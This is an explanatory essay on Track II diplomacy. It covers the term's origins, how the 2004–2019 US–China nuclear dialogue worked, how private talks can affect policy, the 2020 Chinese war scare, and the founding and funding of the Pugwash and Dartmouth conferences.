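# Foundation-funded Track II dialogues between rival states on nuclear weapons and AI

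## What is a Track II dialogue?

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting at which scientists, retired officials and other experts from rival states discuss a problem that divides their governments. The participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Americans and Soviets met for much of the Cold War at the Pugwash and Dartmouth conferences, among others, and Americans and Chinese now hold such meetings on subjects from nuclear strategy to artificial intelligence (AI). Think tanks and universities usually organise the meetings, with money from private foundations and sometimes from governments.

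Track I is official diplomacy between people who speak for their governments. The one meeting on AI that the Biden administration held with Chinese officials was Track I. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, called it "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials meet outside experts but take part in a private capacity. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019. Track II in the strict sense includes no serving officials. The talks on AI and national security that Brookings has held for seven years with Tsinghua University in Beijing are called Track II.

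A backchannel, unlike a Track II dialogue, is a private route for passing messages between governments outside their formal channels. The standard example is Henry Kissinger's secret trips to Beijing in the early 1970s, which prepared for President Nixon's visit. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, counts these trips as Track I because Kissinger travelled as an official on the president's business. The term is used loosely, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that people often call Track 1.5 and Track II "back channel" diplomacy. A government can use an unofficial dialogue to carry a message, but the dialogue can also take place without one.

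### Where the term came from

Joseph Montville, a US Foreign Service officer, and William Davidson, head of the Institute for Psychiatry and Foreign Affairs, published the phrase in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article in the winter 1981–82 issue of *Foreign Policy*. The phrase seems to be slightly older. According to *Our History*, the chronology of Track Two, an organisation whose board Montville chairs, he coined it in 1980 at the Esalen Institute in California, where a group of Americans had met to discuss the poor state of relations with the Soviet Union.

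Davidson and Montville started from the Harvard social psychologist Herbert Kelman's view that conflicts begin in clashing interests and ideologies but that psychological barriers help keep them going. Their definition was quite optimistic. Track two was "unofficial, non-structured interaction", always open-minded and often altruistic, and it assumed that appeals to goodwill and reason could ease a conflict. Montville gave a more sober version in a 1987 essay, which he recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006). There he described a process that helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without the bargaining of a formal negotiation, and he insisted that track two was "in no way a substitute" for official relations.

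Altruism has not held up well as a defining feature. Wheeler calls it an aspiration and points out that participants often come to advance their own views. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says in the Brookings podcast that they rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Peter Jones, a University of Ottawa scholar who runs unofficial talks in South Asia, also objects to the word "diplomacy". In Dawn's *Track-two diplomacy* (2013), he warns participants never to imagine they are conducting secret negotiations, because their job is to work out new ideas with people from the other side.

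### Why Track II and Track 1.5 run together

In practice, Wheeler finds "no hard-and-fast rule" for separating Track II dialogues from Track 1.5 dialogues, which officials attend. People often still call a meeting Track II when only a few officials attend in an unofficial capacity. The US–China nuclear dialogue began under that label, but Track 1.5 became the better description as more officials took part.

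A person who holds no office can still attend on a government's terms, so counting the officials present is not enough to classify a meeting. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012), drawing on earlier work by Jones, extends Track 1.5 to meetings where non-officials act under something close to instructions from their governments. By that definition, a single meeting can be Track II for one delegation and Track 1.5 for the other.

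Many US–China dialogues look like this. The Chinese partners in the nuclear talks were two institutes, one affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and one with the foreign ministry. Wheeler reports that every Chinese institution prominent in such talks has some tie to the national security apparatus, that the authorities normally review and approve prepared remarks, and that Chinese participants have described regular coordination sessions before they travel. The Americans do not know how much further the control goes. At the most official end of the range, Cai reported in the *South China Morning Post* on a "Track 1.5 dialogue" between the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, and the International Liaison Department, the diplomatic arm of the ruling Chinese Communist Party.

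Chinese experts do more than recite official positions. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, recall that from the late 2000s Chinese delegates regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Several argued for official nuclear talks that their government did not want, and one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". American delegates are also less detached from their government than the label "Track II" suggests. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by Founders Pledge, a philanthropic adviser that helps to fund such meetings, describes an unspoken understanding that participants on both sides will brief their own officials, whether or not any official attended, so the label is a poor guide to who hears about a meeting afterwards.

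### One dialogue from start to finish

The nuclear dialogue of 2004–2019 is unusually well documented, so it is a good example of how a round proceeds. Unlike the foundation-funded talks, it was paid for almost entirely by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but the stages are much the same. The witnesses call for some caution. All three are on the American side. David Santoro helped to organise the dialogue, Robert Gromoll attended many rounds as a State Department official, and Wheeler wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helped to organise the early Beijing rounds.

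The Americans began by choosing the topic, and they chose nuclear strategy because they knew so little about China's. Washington had no official contact with Beijing on the subject, and it hoped that unofficial talks would teach it something and lead to official ones. The Chinese were at first uncomfortable discussing subjects such as deterrence, which they associated with the Cold War, and often asked for more time on cooperation against nuclear terrorism. Over the years the agendas expanded to include crisis management and advance notice of missile launches. The American organisers also tried, with mixed success, to keep the latest crisis from taking up the whole meeting.

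The institutes that convene a dialogue choose its participants. On the American side, the conveners were the Center for Strategic and International Studies in the first years and then the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, working with the Naval Postgraduate School. The plan for the Beijing rounds was for a retired four-star officer to lead the American delegation, and by November 2013 about eighty-five people were attending. Retired officials are popular choices because, as Jones explains in Dawn, they know how government works and officials take them seriously, yet they no longer have to defend a position. But people so close to government may think much as serving officials do. On the Chinese side, officers from the PLA's missile force stayed away from the first few rounds, then sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually sat at the table and gave papers. Even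 so, Wheeler thought China was reluctant to send its best-informed strategists.

Before each round, the American organisers consulted the State and Defense departments about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to convey. The Chinese held their own coordination sessions. Officials may also ask a participant to test the other side's reaction to an idea, which practitioners call a trial balloon.

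A round of this kind lasts two or three days. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese participants arrived with stilted talking points in the early years, and that the exchange on Taiwan later became a ritual in which each side stated its position and moved on. Wheeler describes the plenary sessions as repetitive, with a lot of noise relative to content, and finds it tiresome that every session had to begin with a description of the general state of US–China relations. People loosened up in breakout groups and in tabletop exercises, where they played out an imagined crisis.

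Participants also spoke more frankly outside the formal sessions. Chinese participants would catch Americans in the hallway to warn them that Japan might drag the United States into a war with China. Organisers and participants who spoke to Founders Pledge said the real progress happened "at the bar", and several recommended evening drinks to encourage frankness. Conveners may hire interpreters for the formal sessions but normally not for meals, and most of the Americans speak no Chinese, so the frankest conversations tend to depend on how good the Chinese participants' English is.

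The written output of these dialogues varies. After the nuclear rounds, the American conveners compiled reports and published some of them. Other dialogues aim for a text that both delegations accept. In October 2025, four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing between Americans and Chinese about the digital economy produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists the delegates. Outsiders can read a joint text and officials can cite it, but the delegates have to negotiate its wording. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who joined several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

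The last stage is debriefing. The American organisers of the nuclear talks briefed government staffs in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear weapons. Participants expect the other side to report back too, by whatever means. One former official, quoted by Founders Pledge on a US–China dialogue about AI and biological risks, assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted the information to get through. Specialists call passing ideas and information to decision-makers "transfer", and it is often the weak stage. American participants told Wheeler that one of the main failings of such talks was lack of follow-up, as rounds did not build on earlier ones and even modest ideas seldom led to government action.

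### Non-attribution and the value of meeting again

At the start of each nuclear round, the organisers announced that everyone was speaking in a private capacity and that nobody should quote a participant by name. Most Track II meetings have similar rules, usually the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not disclose who said it.

An article by Liu Chong, a Chinese arms control scholar, gives an example of this. In the article, which Sinification published in translation as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu describes a round in Shanghai in March 2024. Liu writes that "a well-known American scholar" had said the United States could accept a China able to strike back with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. Liu reports this argument, which matters a good deal to Chinese planners, without naming the scholar.

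The rule protects a speaker from the press and public embarrassment, but it offers little protection from the speaker's own colleagues, who are in the same room and will write their own reports. Santoro and Gromoll acknowledge that nobody on either side believed they had a free hand. The unofficial setting also protects governments, because they can disown anything that was said.

This helps to explain why conveners put such weight on bringing the same people back. Participants who might be punished for an indiscretion need time to find out whom they can trust. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years before the Chinese would say that a subject was under review in Beijing, or that officials there were arguing about it. The two sides also needed some four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so an American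 who spoke of strengthening it caused alarm. Familiarity also made it easier to notice when the other side was angrier or more confident than usual. Wheeler's study, which is less enthusiastic, similarly finds that the talks taught the Americans something about Chinese nuclear thinking, but only through slow accumulation.

Mutual understanding built up in a dialogue can also be lost. Santoro and Gromoll felt that it declined in theirs from the early 2010s, as the wider relationship worsened. Liu returned from Shanghai, after the long pandemic break, with the impression that the scholars' earlier points of agreement were weakening. On this evidence, regular meetings seem necessary for candour between rivals, but they do not protect it from outside politics.

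Nuclear rivals have reason to talk because each could destroy the other, and a misread signal could start a war that neither wants. The United States and China have a comparable reason to talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both countries fear that it will help terrorists or criminals mount cyber and biological attacks, or lead the two states into a conflict by accident.

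These meetings all raise two questions. The first is whether governments acted differently than they would have without the talks. The second is why private foundations pay for the talks when security is the responsibility of states.

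## How could private talks change what a government does?

A Track II dialogue can change what a government does only if someone learns something useful at the meeting and takes it home, and an official then acts on it. Writing on the subject tends to skip these steps and speak of "building trust". Founders Pledge drew on the literature and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers to describe seven overlapping routes from dialogue to policy. It presents these as ways dialogues can work and doesn't claim to prove that they do. Founders Pledge funds dialogues, so it has an interest in finding that they work.

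Herbert Kelman, the psychologist whose work Davidson and Montville built on, ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. Many observers credit the workshops with preparing the Oslo accords of the 1990s. He thought unofficial talks can prepare official ones by developing people who later become negotiators, supplying specific ideas for a negotiation, and helping create a political climate in which negotiation is possible. Founders Pledge's longer list includes effects that matter even if no negotiation takes place.

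### Correcting a misjudged threat

The first of these effects concerns the security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950. A state that feels insecure builds up its forces. Its rival cannot see the motive, suspects that an attack is planned and builds up its own forces, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both end up less safe, although neither intended to attack.

Founders Pledge gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the Nixon administration renounced such weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a scientist from the programme who later defected, wrote that the Soviets had "no doubt" offensive work continued in America, even though their spies could find no concrete evidence. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests more contact between experts might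 have prevented this. That seems optimistic, since people who discounted their own spies' failure to find evidence would probably have discounted American scientists' assurances too.

A dialogue can break such a spiral only if a participant learns something about the other side's intentions or capabilities and reports it. Intelligence analysts then compare the report with what they know from other sources, and policy changes only if their assessment does. The main weakness in this process is that what the participant heard may not be credible. Founders Pledge describes the problem in Bayesian terms, with trust affecting both what people believe beforehand and how much new information changes their beliefs.

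Reassurances given in private talks are weak evidence unless they come with something that would be hard to fake. Suppose an American analyst thinks a Chinese weapons programme is equally likely to be defensive or offensive, and a Chinese scientist says it is defensive. A scientist from a defensive programme would always say so, but one from an offensive programme might say so nine times out of ten. The analyst's confidence that the programme is defensive should then rise only from 50% to about 53%. If the scientist instead offers evidence that a defensive programme could always produce, but an offensive one only one time in five, the figure rises to 83%.

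Participants also notice things nobody meant to tell them, such as who attends, who defers to whom, and how colleagues treat a scientist who worries about safety. These clues can matter more than a prepared statement. They can also show that the other side really is hostile, in which case the dialogue should reduce trust.

Some conveners argue more simply that people who meet their rivals become less prejudiced against them. Some evidence from other settings supports this. A 2006 meta-analysis found a correlation of about −0.2 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounted for around 5% of the variation. But much of this research began with race relations among students, and nobody has shown how one delegate's warmer feelings change a ministry's policy, and Founders Pledge chose not to rely on this argument.

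### Doing work that officials have no time for

Political scientists describe some lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", in which the lobbyist provides free research and drafting to a legislator who already agrees, rather than trying to change the legislator's mind. Founders Pledge calls the equivalent in foreign affairs a diplomatic subsidy, preparatory work that outside experts do for officials who lack the time, knowledge or political freedom to do it. The standard example is the sealed seismic detectors that Pugwash scientists proposed for monitoring a nuclear test ban. David Edelman, the former official in the Brookings talks, says people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies of every element", and rely on outside experts to explore possible directions.

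A subsidy of this kind helps only officials who already want an agreement. It also depends on experts being able to settle technical questions on their merits, which they cannot always do. In 1959 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the American delegation at technical talks in Geneva on how to detect nuclear tests in space. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) quotes his judgment that the attempt to separate science from politics was "essentially a failure". Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviets argued that verification would be easier than the Americans believed, and each side's position suited its government. Those scientists were official delegates, and participants in an unofficial meeting have somewhat more freedom to depart from their government's position. Panofsky still thought the later treaty ban on tests in space relied heavily on the Geneva work.

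Participants can also bring ideas from the talks into government when they later take office. Wang notes that Jerome Wiesner took part in Pugwash before becoming President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and the historian Niall Ferguson, as retold by Founders Pledge, traces part of the opening to China to those meetings. Pugwash contacts led to an invitation to Prague, where in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czech with links to intelligence, told Kissinger that the Soviets were worried about a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. This surprised Kissinger, who became national security adviser two years later and could then use the information.

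Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash changed the outcome, and the doubt seems right. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border by 1969, so any national security adviser might have seen the opportunity. Kissinger also got the job partly by luck, since the candidate he favoured, Nelson Rockefeller, had lost to Nixon. Conveners can invite people who seem likely to hold office, but they can't know who will, or whether the discussions will still matter by then.

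### Floating terms for military talks

Officials can use private talks to test whether an idea is worth proposing formally, without risking a public rebuff. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, wrote that talks between American and Soviet scientists had sometimes served as an informal backchannel for considering arms control initiatives.

The other side may misjudge who is behind the idea. If the participant is very discreet, listeners may mistake an official proposal for a professor's opinion and not report it. But making the official backing plain makes the proposal harder for the government to disown.

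The clearest recent example is the effort to resume direct military talks between the United States and China, which China cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR in September 2026 that American officials then "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about resuming the talks, including how senior the participants should be and what they should discuss. The officials then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communications at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

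Beran's account is better evidence than most because she was describing, under her own name, what her own side did, but she is the only source. She did not say which dialogues carried the ideas or how the Chinese participants responded, and no Chinese account confirms that Beijing recognised the ideas as official soundings. When she spoke to NPR, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues, so she had some reason to speak well of them.

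The claim is limited even if every detail is right, because the US government already wanted to resume the talks and formal negotiators made the deal. The dialogues may have shown the negotiators which terms to propose and saved some time. Her account doesn't establish whether the talks would have resumed at Woodside without the dialogues.

### Outlasting a government and raising new dangers

Unofficial contacts can also preserve work through a change of government. Founders Pledge gives the example of a president who makes progress with a rival on some dangerous technology, then loses an election to someone uninterested in the subject. Like a shadow cabinet, a Track II dialogue could continue the work, perhaps with the officials who had just lost their jobs, and pass it on to a later administration. This fails if the dialogue has no supporters in the winning party, and Founders Pledge finds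 that some dialogues lean slightly liberal. It therefore advises conveners to include conservatives, especially since Republican presidents have historically found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. A hostile administration could also make it difficult to hold meetings with the Chinese at all.

Founders Pledge thinks the strongest way for private talks to change policy is to put a new danger on officials' agenda. Officials are busy with urgent matters and may not know that a technology a few years away should worry them. Scientists can raise the danger through a joint public statement, a private briefing or a personal friend of the president. A meeting of well-connected people from two countries can bring it to both governments at once, including one, like China's, that foreign foundations can't easily lobby. The meeting may also embarrass the less prepared side into doing its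 own research. For example, if the Americans keep bringing long papers on the misuse of AI, Chinese experts may feel they should write some too.

The main weakness here is that a warning from foreigners, backed by foreign money, can look like an attempt to slow a competitor down. Founders Pledge recommends using funders from neutral countries and opening with something like "we think this problem is important; what do you think?" Getting a danger onto the agenda is a modest result, because officials who accept that it is real may still do nothing about it.

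### The Chinese war scare of 2020

In a crisis, participants can pass on a warning at a meeting or contact people they know from earlier ones. The warning is useful only if it quickly reaches a decision-maker who believes it. Founders Pledge's main example dates from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the Trump administration would attack in the South China Sea before the November election. A former US policymaker then at the Defense Department told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials "sent signals through some of our track 2 dialogues" and through Track 1.5 meetings. According to this person, the warnings were passed up to the Pentagon's leaders, who felt they had to call their Chinese counterparts and promise that no attack was coming.

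The calls certainly took place. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. Milley later testified to senators that he was responding to "concerning intelligence" about Chinese fears, according to PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*.

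The evidence that unofficial dialogues played a part is much weaker. The timeline Milley gave Congress in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders* dates the start of the scare to August 2020, when "multiple PRC scholars" voiced alarm that Trump would provoke a conflict to win the election. This fits the anonymous account quite well. But Milley did not write where the scholars had spoken, and it could have been in articles or interviews. The timeline lists no Track II or Track 1.5 meeting, and Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis* doesn't mention one either. Its three unnamed sources said that Pentagon officials grew concerned in mid-October because of intelligence reports. The defense secretary, Mark Esper, then had his policy office send Beijing a reassuring message, which Milley repeated in his call. Esper also postponed a planned exercise in Asia until after the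 election.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, national security adviser Robert O'Brien and John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, have denied that there was a scare, saying they saw no sign of one (Washington Times, 2021). But the newspaper also found that the concern had stayed within the Pentagon, so their not having seen it is weak evidence that there was no scare. An unnamed military source told the South China Morning Post that the PLA had been worried, though mainly that Washington was trying to goad it into retaliating.

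On 29 October, a PLA spokesman acknowledged the rumours and said Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a crisis. This is the best public evidence that the reassurance reached China. The spokesman made the statement the day before Milley's call, so Esper's message must have arrived before it. In its 2021 report on the Chinese military, summarised in Breaking Defense's *One of the largest shifts in global geostrategic power* (2021), the Pentagon concluded that the two generals' calls and other communications had helped to prevent an escalation, though it was judging its own work.

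One anonymous witness credits the dialogues with an early warning, and nobody has corroborated the claim. Even if the witness is right, the Pentagon had other warnings. By mid-October, PLA officers had complained directly, Chinese state media had speculated about an "October surprise", and the PLA had lodged several formal protests. On 22 October, after these warnings, Esper told Milley to contact Li. The dialogues may have given the Pentagon more time or made China's fear seem more genuine, but Esper would very probably have heard of it without them. The reassurance went through official channels. Milley wrote that a call to Li took days or weeks to arrange, and that delay is one reason to want other contacts in a crisis.

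### Why a closed state may be easier to influence

Early theories of how citizens influence foreign governments assumed that unofficial talks work best on open societies, where outsiders can argue with officials, legislators and the press, as the political scientist Matthew Evangelista explains in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*. Under those theories, the Soviet Union was one of the least likely places for foreign scientists to have any effect, and military policy was the least likely subject.

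In *Unarmed Forces*, a history based on Russian archives and interviews, Evangelista finds that scientists and physicians working across the Cold War divide at times played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy. Soviet secrecy helped them, because even basic figures on the military balance were so closely held that Soviet moderates depended on foreign colleagues for them. Centralisation helped too, because a scientist who persuaded the general secretary of the Communist Party could overcome strong resistance from the military and the arms industry. The two groups of scientists also complemented each other, because at times the Americans knew more about the dangers, while their Soviet colleagues had the access to leaders that the Americans lacked.

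Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that as that system collapsed after 1989, such activists were freer to promote their policies but less effective in getting them carried out. More people could speak in a more open state, but persuading the leader was no longer enough to change policy. This supports Evangelista's explanation, although so much else changed in those years that the comparison can't isolate one cause.

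The same features make this kind of influence fragile. It depends on a few people with access, on a leader who will listen, and on the party's consent to the meetings. In early 1960, for example, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva.

Founders Pledge sees a possible parallel between China and the Soviet Union. The Chinese party-state took its structure from the Soviet one, including a Politburo and a general secretary, and Xi Jinping has centralised power further. But Founders Pledge calls the comparison a major uncertainty, and a centralised state may be the hardest kind to influence if its leader isn't interested.

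*Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) finds that Chinese experts' influence depends on their closeness to the party-state and on how clearly the leadership signals that it wants advice. When demand for advice is high, even experts far from the centre can have influence. Analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, for instance, helped to shape Beijing's arguments for reforming global economic governance. Since 2016, however, the authorities have tightened their control of university scholars, limiting their foreign travel and their meetings and joint work with foreigners, while giving think tanks bigger budgets and a larger role in policy.

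If Mokry is right, a convener choosing Chinese participants should consider both their connections and what Beijing is currently asking its experts about. But Mokry traces ideas from experts' writings into official rhetoric, and does not show that they changed a military decision. The ideas were also Chinese, and it is unclear whether an American scientist's ideas could enter official rhetoric the same way. Restrictions on contact with foreigners make this less likely than it was a decade ago.

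### Spies, false information and crossed wires

The most common objection is that dialogues create opportunities for espionage. One person told Founders Pledge that some are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Their presence does little harm when the Americans want Beijing to hear what they say, but it puts secrets and technical knowledge at risk. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, complained that scientific exchanges had given the Soviets direct access to militarily significant technology. Policy discussions reveal less than laboratory work, and conveners can put sensitive subjects off limits. That boundary is harder to draw for AI because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

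A rival can also use the meetings to mislead. If Chinese participants exaggerated what their weapons or AI systems could do, Americans who believed them might speed up the race the dialogue was meant to slow. Founders Pledge advises conveners to ask for evidence, question participants afterwards about what they heard, and compare claims across several dialogues. The last precaution is still largely theoretical because, according to Founders Pledge, coordination between dialogues is ad hoc and very limited.

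Some critics see the 2020 episode this way. A former State Department official told The Washington Times that Beijing has long used talk of an impending American attack as propaganda aimed at decision-makers such as Milley. The official may be right, and one anonymous account of private warnings isn't enough to tell. But even if the fear was feigned, reassuring Beijing required little more than a few calls and a delayed exercise, and ignoring real fear could have been far worse. The case for reassurance would weaken if Beijing learned that it could win larger concessions by sounding alarmed.

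The suspicion that a whole dialogue serves a foreign government goes back at least to the Cold War. The Soviet and East German security services, the KGB and the Stasi, funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. One Reagan administration official described the leaders of Pugwash as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Conveners can check where their money comes from and warn participants about whom they will meet, but a government can still exploit a dialogue that it sincerely supports. Beijing may have similar worries about American foundations.

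Lastly, unofficial talks can get in the way of official ones. If private Americans hint at softer terms than their government is offering, the other side may hold out for them. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids this in principle, by making certain unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Founders Pledge recommends keeping officials informed, which also makes them more likely to use the results. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who takes part in economic talks with the Chinese, told NPR that Track II needs some support from both governments to work. He thinks it can "buy time" and prepare the ground but can't make up for a lack of leadership.

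## Who started the Cold War dialogues, and who paid for them?

A few private individuals started each of the two best-known Cold War dialogues, Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conference. An industrialist financed the first Pugwash meetings, and the Ford Foundation financed the first Dartmouth meeting. Neither dialogue was fully private on the Soviet side, because the Communist Party decided who could meet foreigners.

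### Cyrus Eaton and the first Pugwash meetings

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a statement on the danger of nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The manifesto told its readers to "learn to think in a new way" and called on scientists to meet. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project on moral grounds, did most of the organising.

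Two rich men offered to pay for a conference, as the historian Carola Sachse (2020) recounts in *Patronage Impossible*. Cyrus Eaton, whose businesses included coal, steel and a railway, wrote to Russell within days, offering to finance it if it took place at his country lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate, wanted it in Monte Carlo. Russell's circle disliked such conditions and planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis of late 1956 made travel too uncertain, and they accepted Eaton's offer.

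Twenty-three people took part in the meeting in July 1957. The official count is twenty-two because the organisers left out Eric Burhop, a left-leaning Australian physicist, to make the group look more politically moderate. The mood seems to have been friendly. In a letter written that week (*Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, 1957), Anne Eaton described four tired Soviets arriving after an eighteen-hour journey. One of them, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, had the same grey Homburg as Cyrus Eaton, and the two hats were "regularly claimed for the wrong ideology".

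Eaton alone paid for this conference and the next one, in Quebec in March 1958. His Cleveland office also did much of the work. At the Quebec meeting his assistant, Betty Royon, and her helpers processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes, and later that year the office sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists around the world. The third conference, in Austria in September 1958, received Austrian public money, but the Americans had to raise their own fares. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. In July 1959 the scientists held a meeting near Vienna without Eaton's money or staff, and Rotblat thought it was poorly organised. A month later they returned to Pugwash as Eaton's guests.

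By then the American scientists badly wanted to be rid of Eaton, their patron. He called for friendship with the Soviet Union, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television, and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. He also held other conferences at the lodge, including some for college deans and humanists, and he and the newspapers made little effort to distinguish them from the scientists' meetings. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had been complaining to Rotblat about this since 1957.

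Eaton's reputation also made it harder to find other donors. In early 1960 the Ford Foundation turned down a request for money, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed that Eaton was already paying enough. That September a news agency quoted Eaton on why "his" scientists' conference would meet in Moscow. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues then announced in print that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor shaped their content, and could attend in future only as a guest. The Soviet members of the organising committee had argued against a break. One of them, the chemist Alexander Topchiev, thought his colleagues were exaggerating the matter.

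Sachse argues that American anti-communism shaped how Rabinowitch and the others saw the problem. That seems right, since the same behaviour alarmed the British and Soviet members less. But any group that depends on one outspoken donor will find it hard to look neutral, whatever the donor's politics. The suspicion also continued after the break. In May 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a study claiming that communists had exploited the conferences, with twelve pages on Eaton.

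### Paying for Pugwash after Eaton

Without Eaton, Pugwash was nearly always short of money. Karnofsky's *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) summarises a review by the historian Paul Rubinson, which the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded. In 1963 the American Pugwash group thought it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 dollars. In most years it got roughly half that. It took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent all but $500. In October 1965 it was about $9,000 short of what it needed for the coming months.

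The Ford Foundation rescued the conferences financially in 1965 and 1966, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. By then Eaton was no longer involved, and the Kennedy administration had taken a friendlier view of the conferences, which several of its scientific advisers had attended. Either change might explain why Ford became more willing to pay. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Rubinson's overall finding is that philanthropic funders were the main backers.

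Each national group paid for its own scientists' travel. The conferences' central committee tried to help people who had no other source of money, but it often could not, so fewer scientists from remote countries came. The Soviet Union had no private foundations, so the state paid for the Soviet group. It also controlled attendance, because delegations needed permission from the Communist Party's Central Committee. But the Soviet scientists could offer to host a conference in their own capital, which the Americans could not. When Rabinowitch and his colleagues accepted the invitation to Moscow for 1960, they had not even explored holding a conference in the United States.

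American foundations have continued to support Pugwash since the Cold War. The MacArthur Foundation's *American Academy of Arts and Sciences, United States Pugwash Committee* lists six grants totalling $825,000 between 1989 and 2000. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave the international organisation $200,000 in 2023 for dialogues on reducing nuclear risks. Pugwash's current and recent funders also include the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Cyrus Eaton Foundation and Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

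### Norman Cousins and the Dartmouth Conference

Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and a founder of the anti-nuclear group SANE, wanted prominent citizens, not just scientists, to talk to the Soviets. He had known President Eisenhower since the late 1940s. According to Stewart, in *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue*, Cousins took the idea to Moscow in May 1959 with Eisenhower's blessing. Later accounts gave Eisenhower a larger role. By 1984, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record* was saying that the conference began "at the urging of President Eisenhower". Stewart's version is more likely, because he describes in detail how Cousins developed the idea and won support for it.

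In Moscow, Cousins had to persuade the Soviet Peace Committee, which answered to the International Department of the party's Central Committee. The committee had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet, and its leaders doubted that their superiors would agree. Approval came in October 1959. Alice Bobrysheva, who interpreted for the Soviet side and later wrote a memoir, was convinced that only Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, could have given it. She had no document to prove this, but the second meeting took place at a Crimean resort for senior party officials, next door to Khrushchev's villa, which suggests he took an interest.

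The first meeting ran from 28 October to 4 November 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The ten Soviets included a composer, a film director and the head of the country's Baptist union. Their chairman was a playwright who sat in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. The Americans included George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow; the economist Walt Rostow; and Jerome Wiesner, the future White House science adviser. Cousins also invited the choreographer Agnes de Mille, because he thought people with varied backgrounds would do most to undermine Soviet stereotypes of America. Everyone was supposed to speak as a private citizen, though Stewart admits that even the word "private" had little meaning in the Soviet Union.

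The Ford Foundation paid for the meeting and the American participants, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). One Ford official helped to plan the conference and another joined the discussions. Ford then paid for the Americans' travel to the Crimea. It had rejected Pugwash a few months earlier for being too political, although both dialogues brought Americans and Soviets together to talk about disarmament. Ford probably treated them differently because the Dartmouth meeting had official approval. Cousins had planned it in consultation with the State Department, and it was part of an exchange programme that the two governments had agreed.

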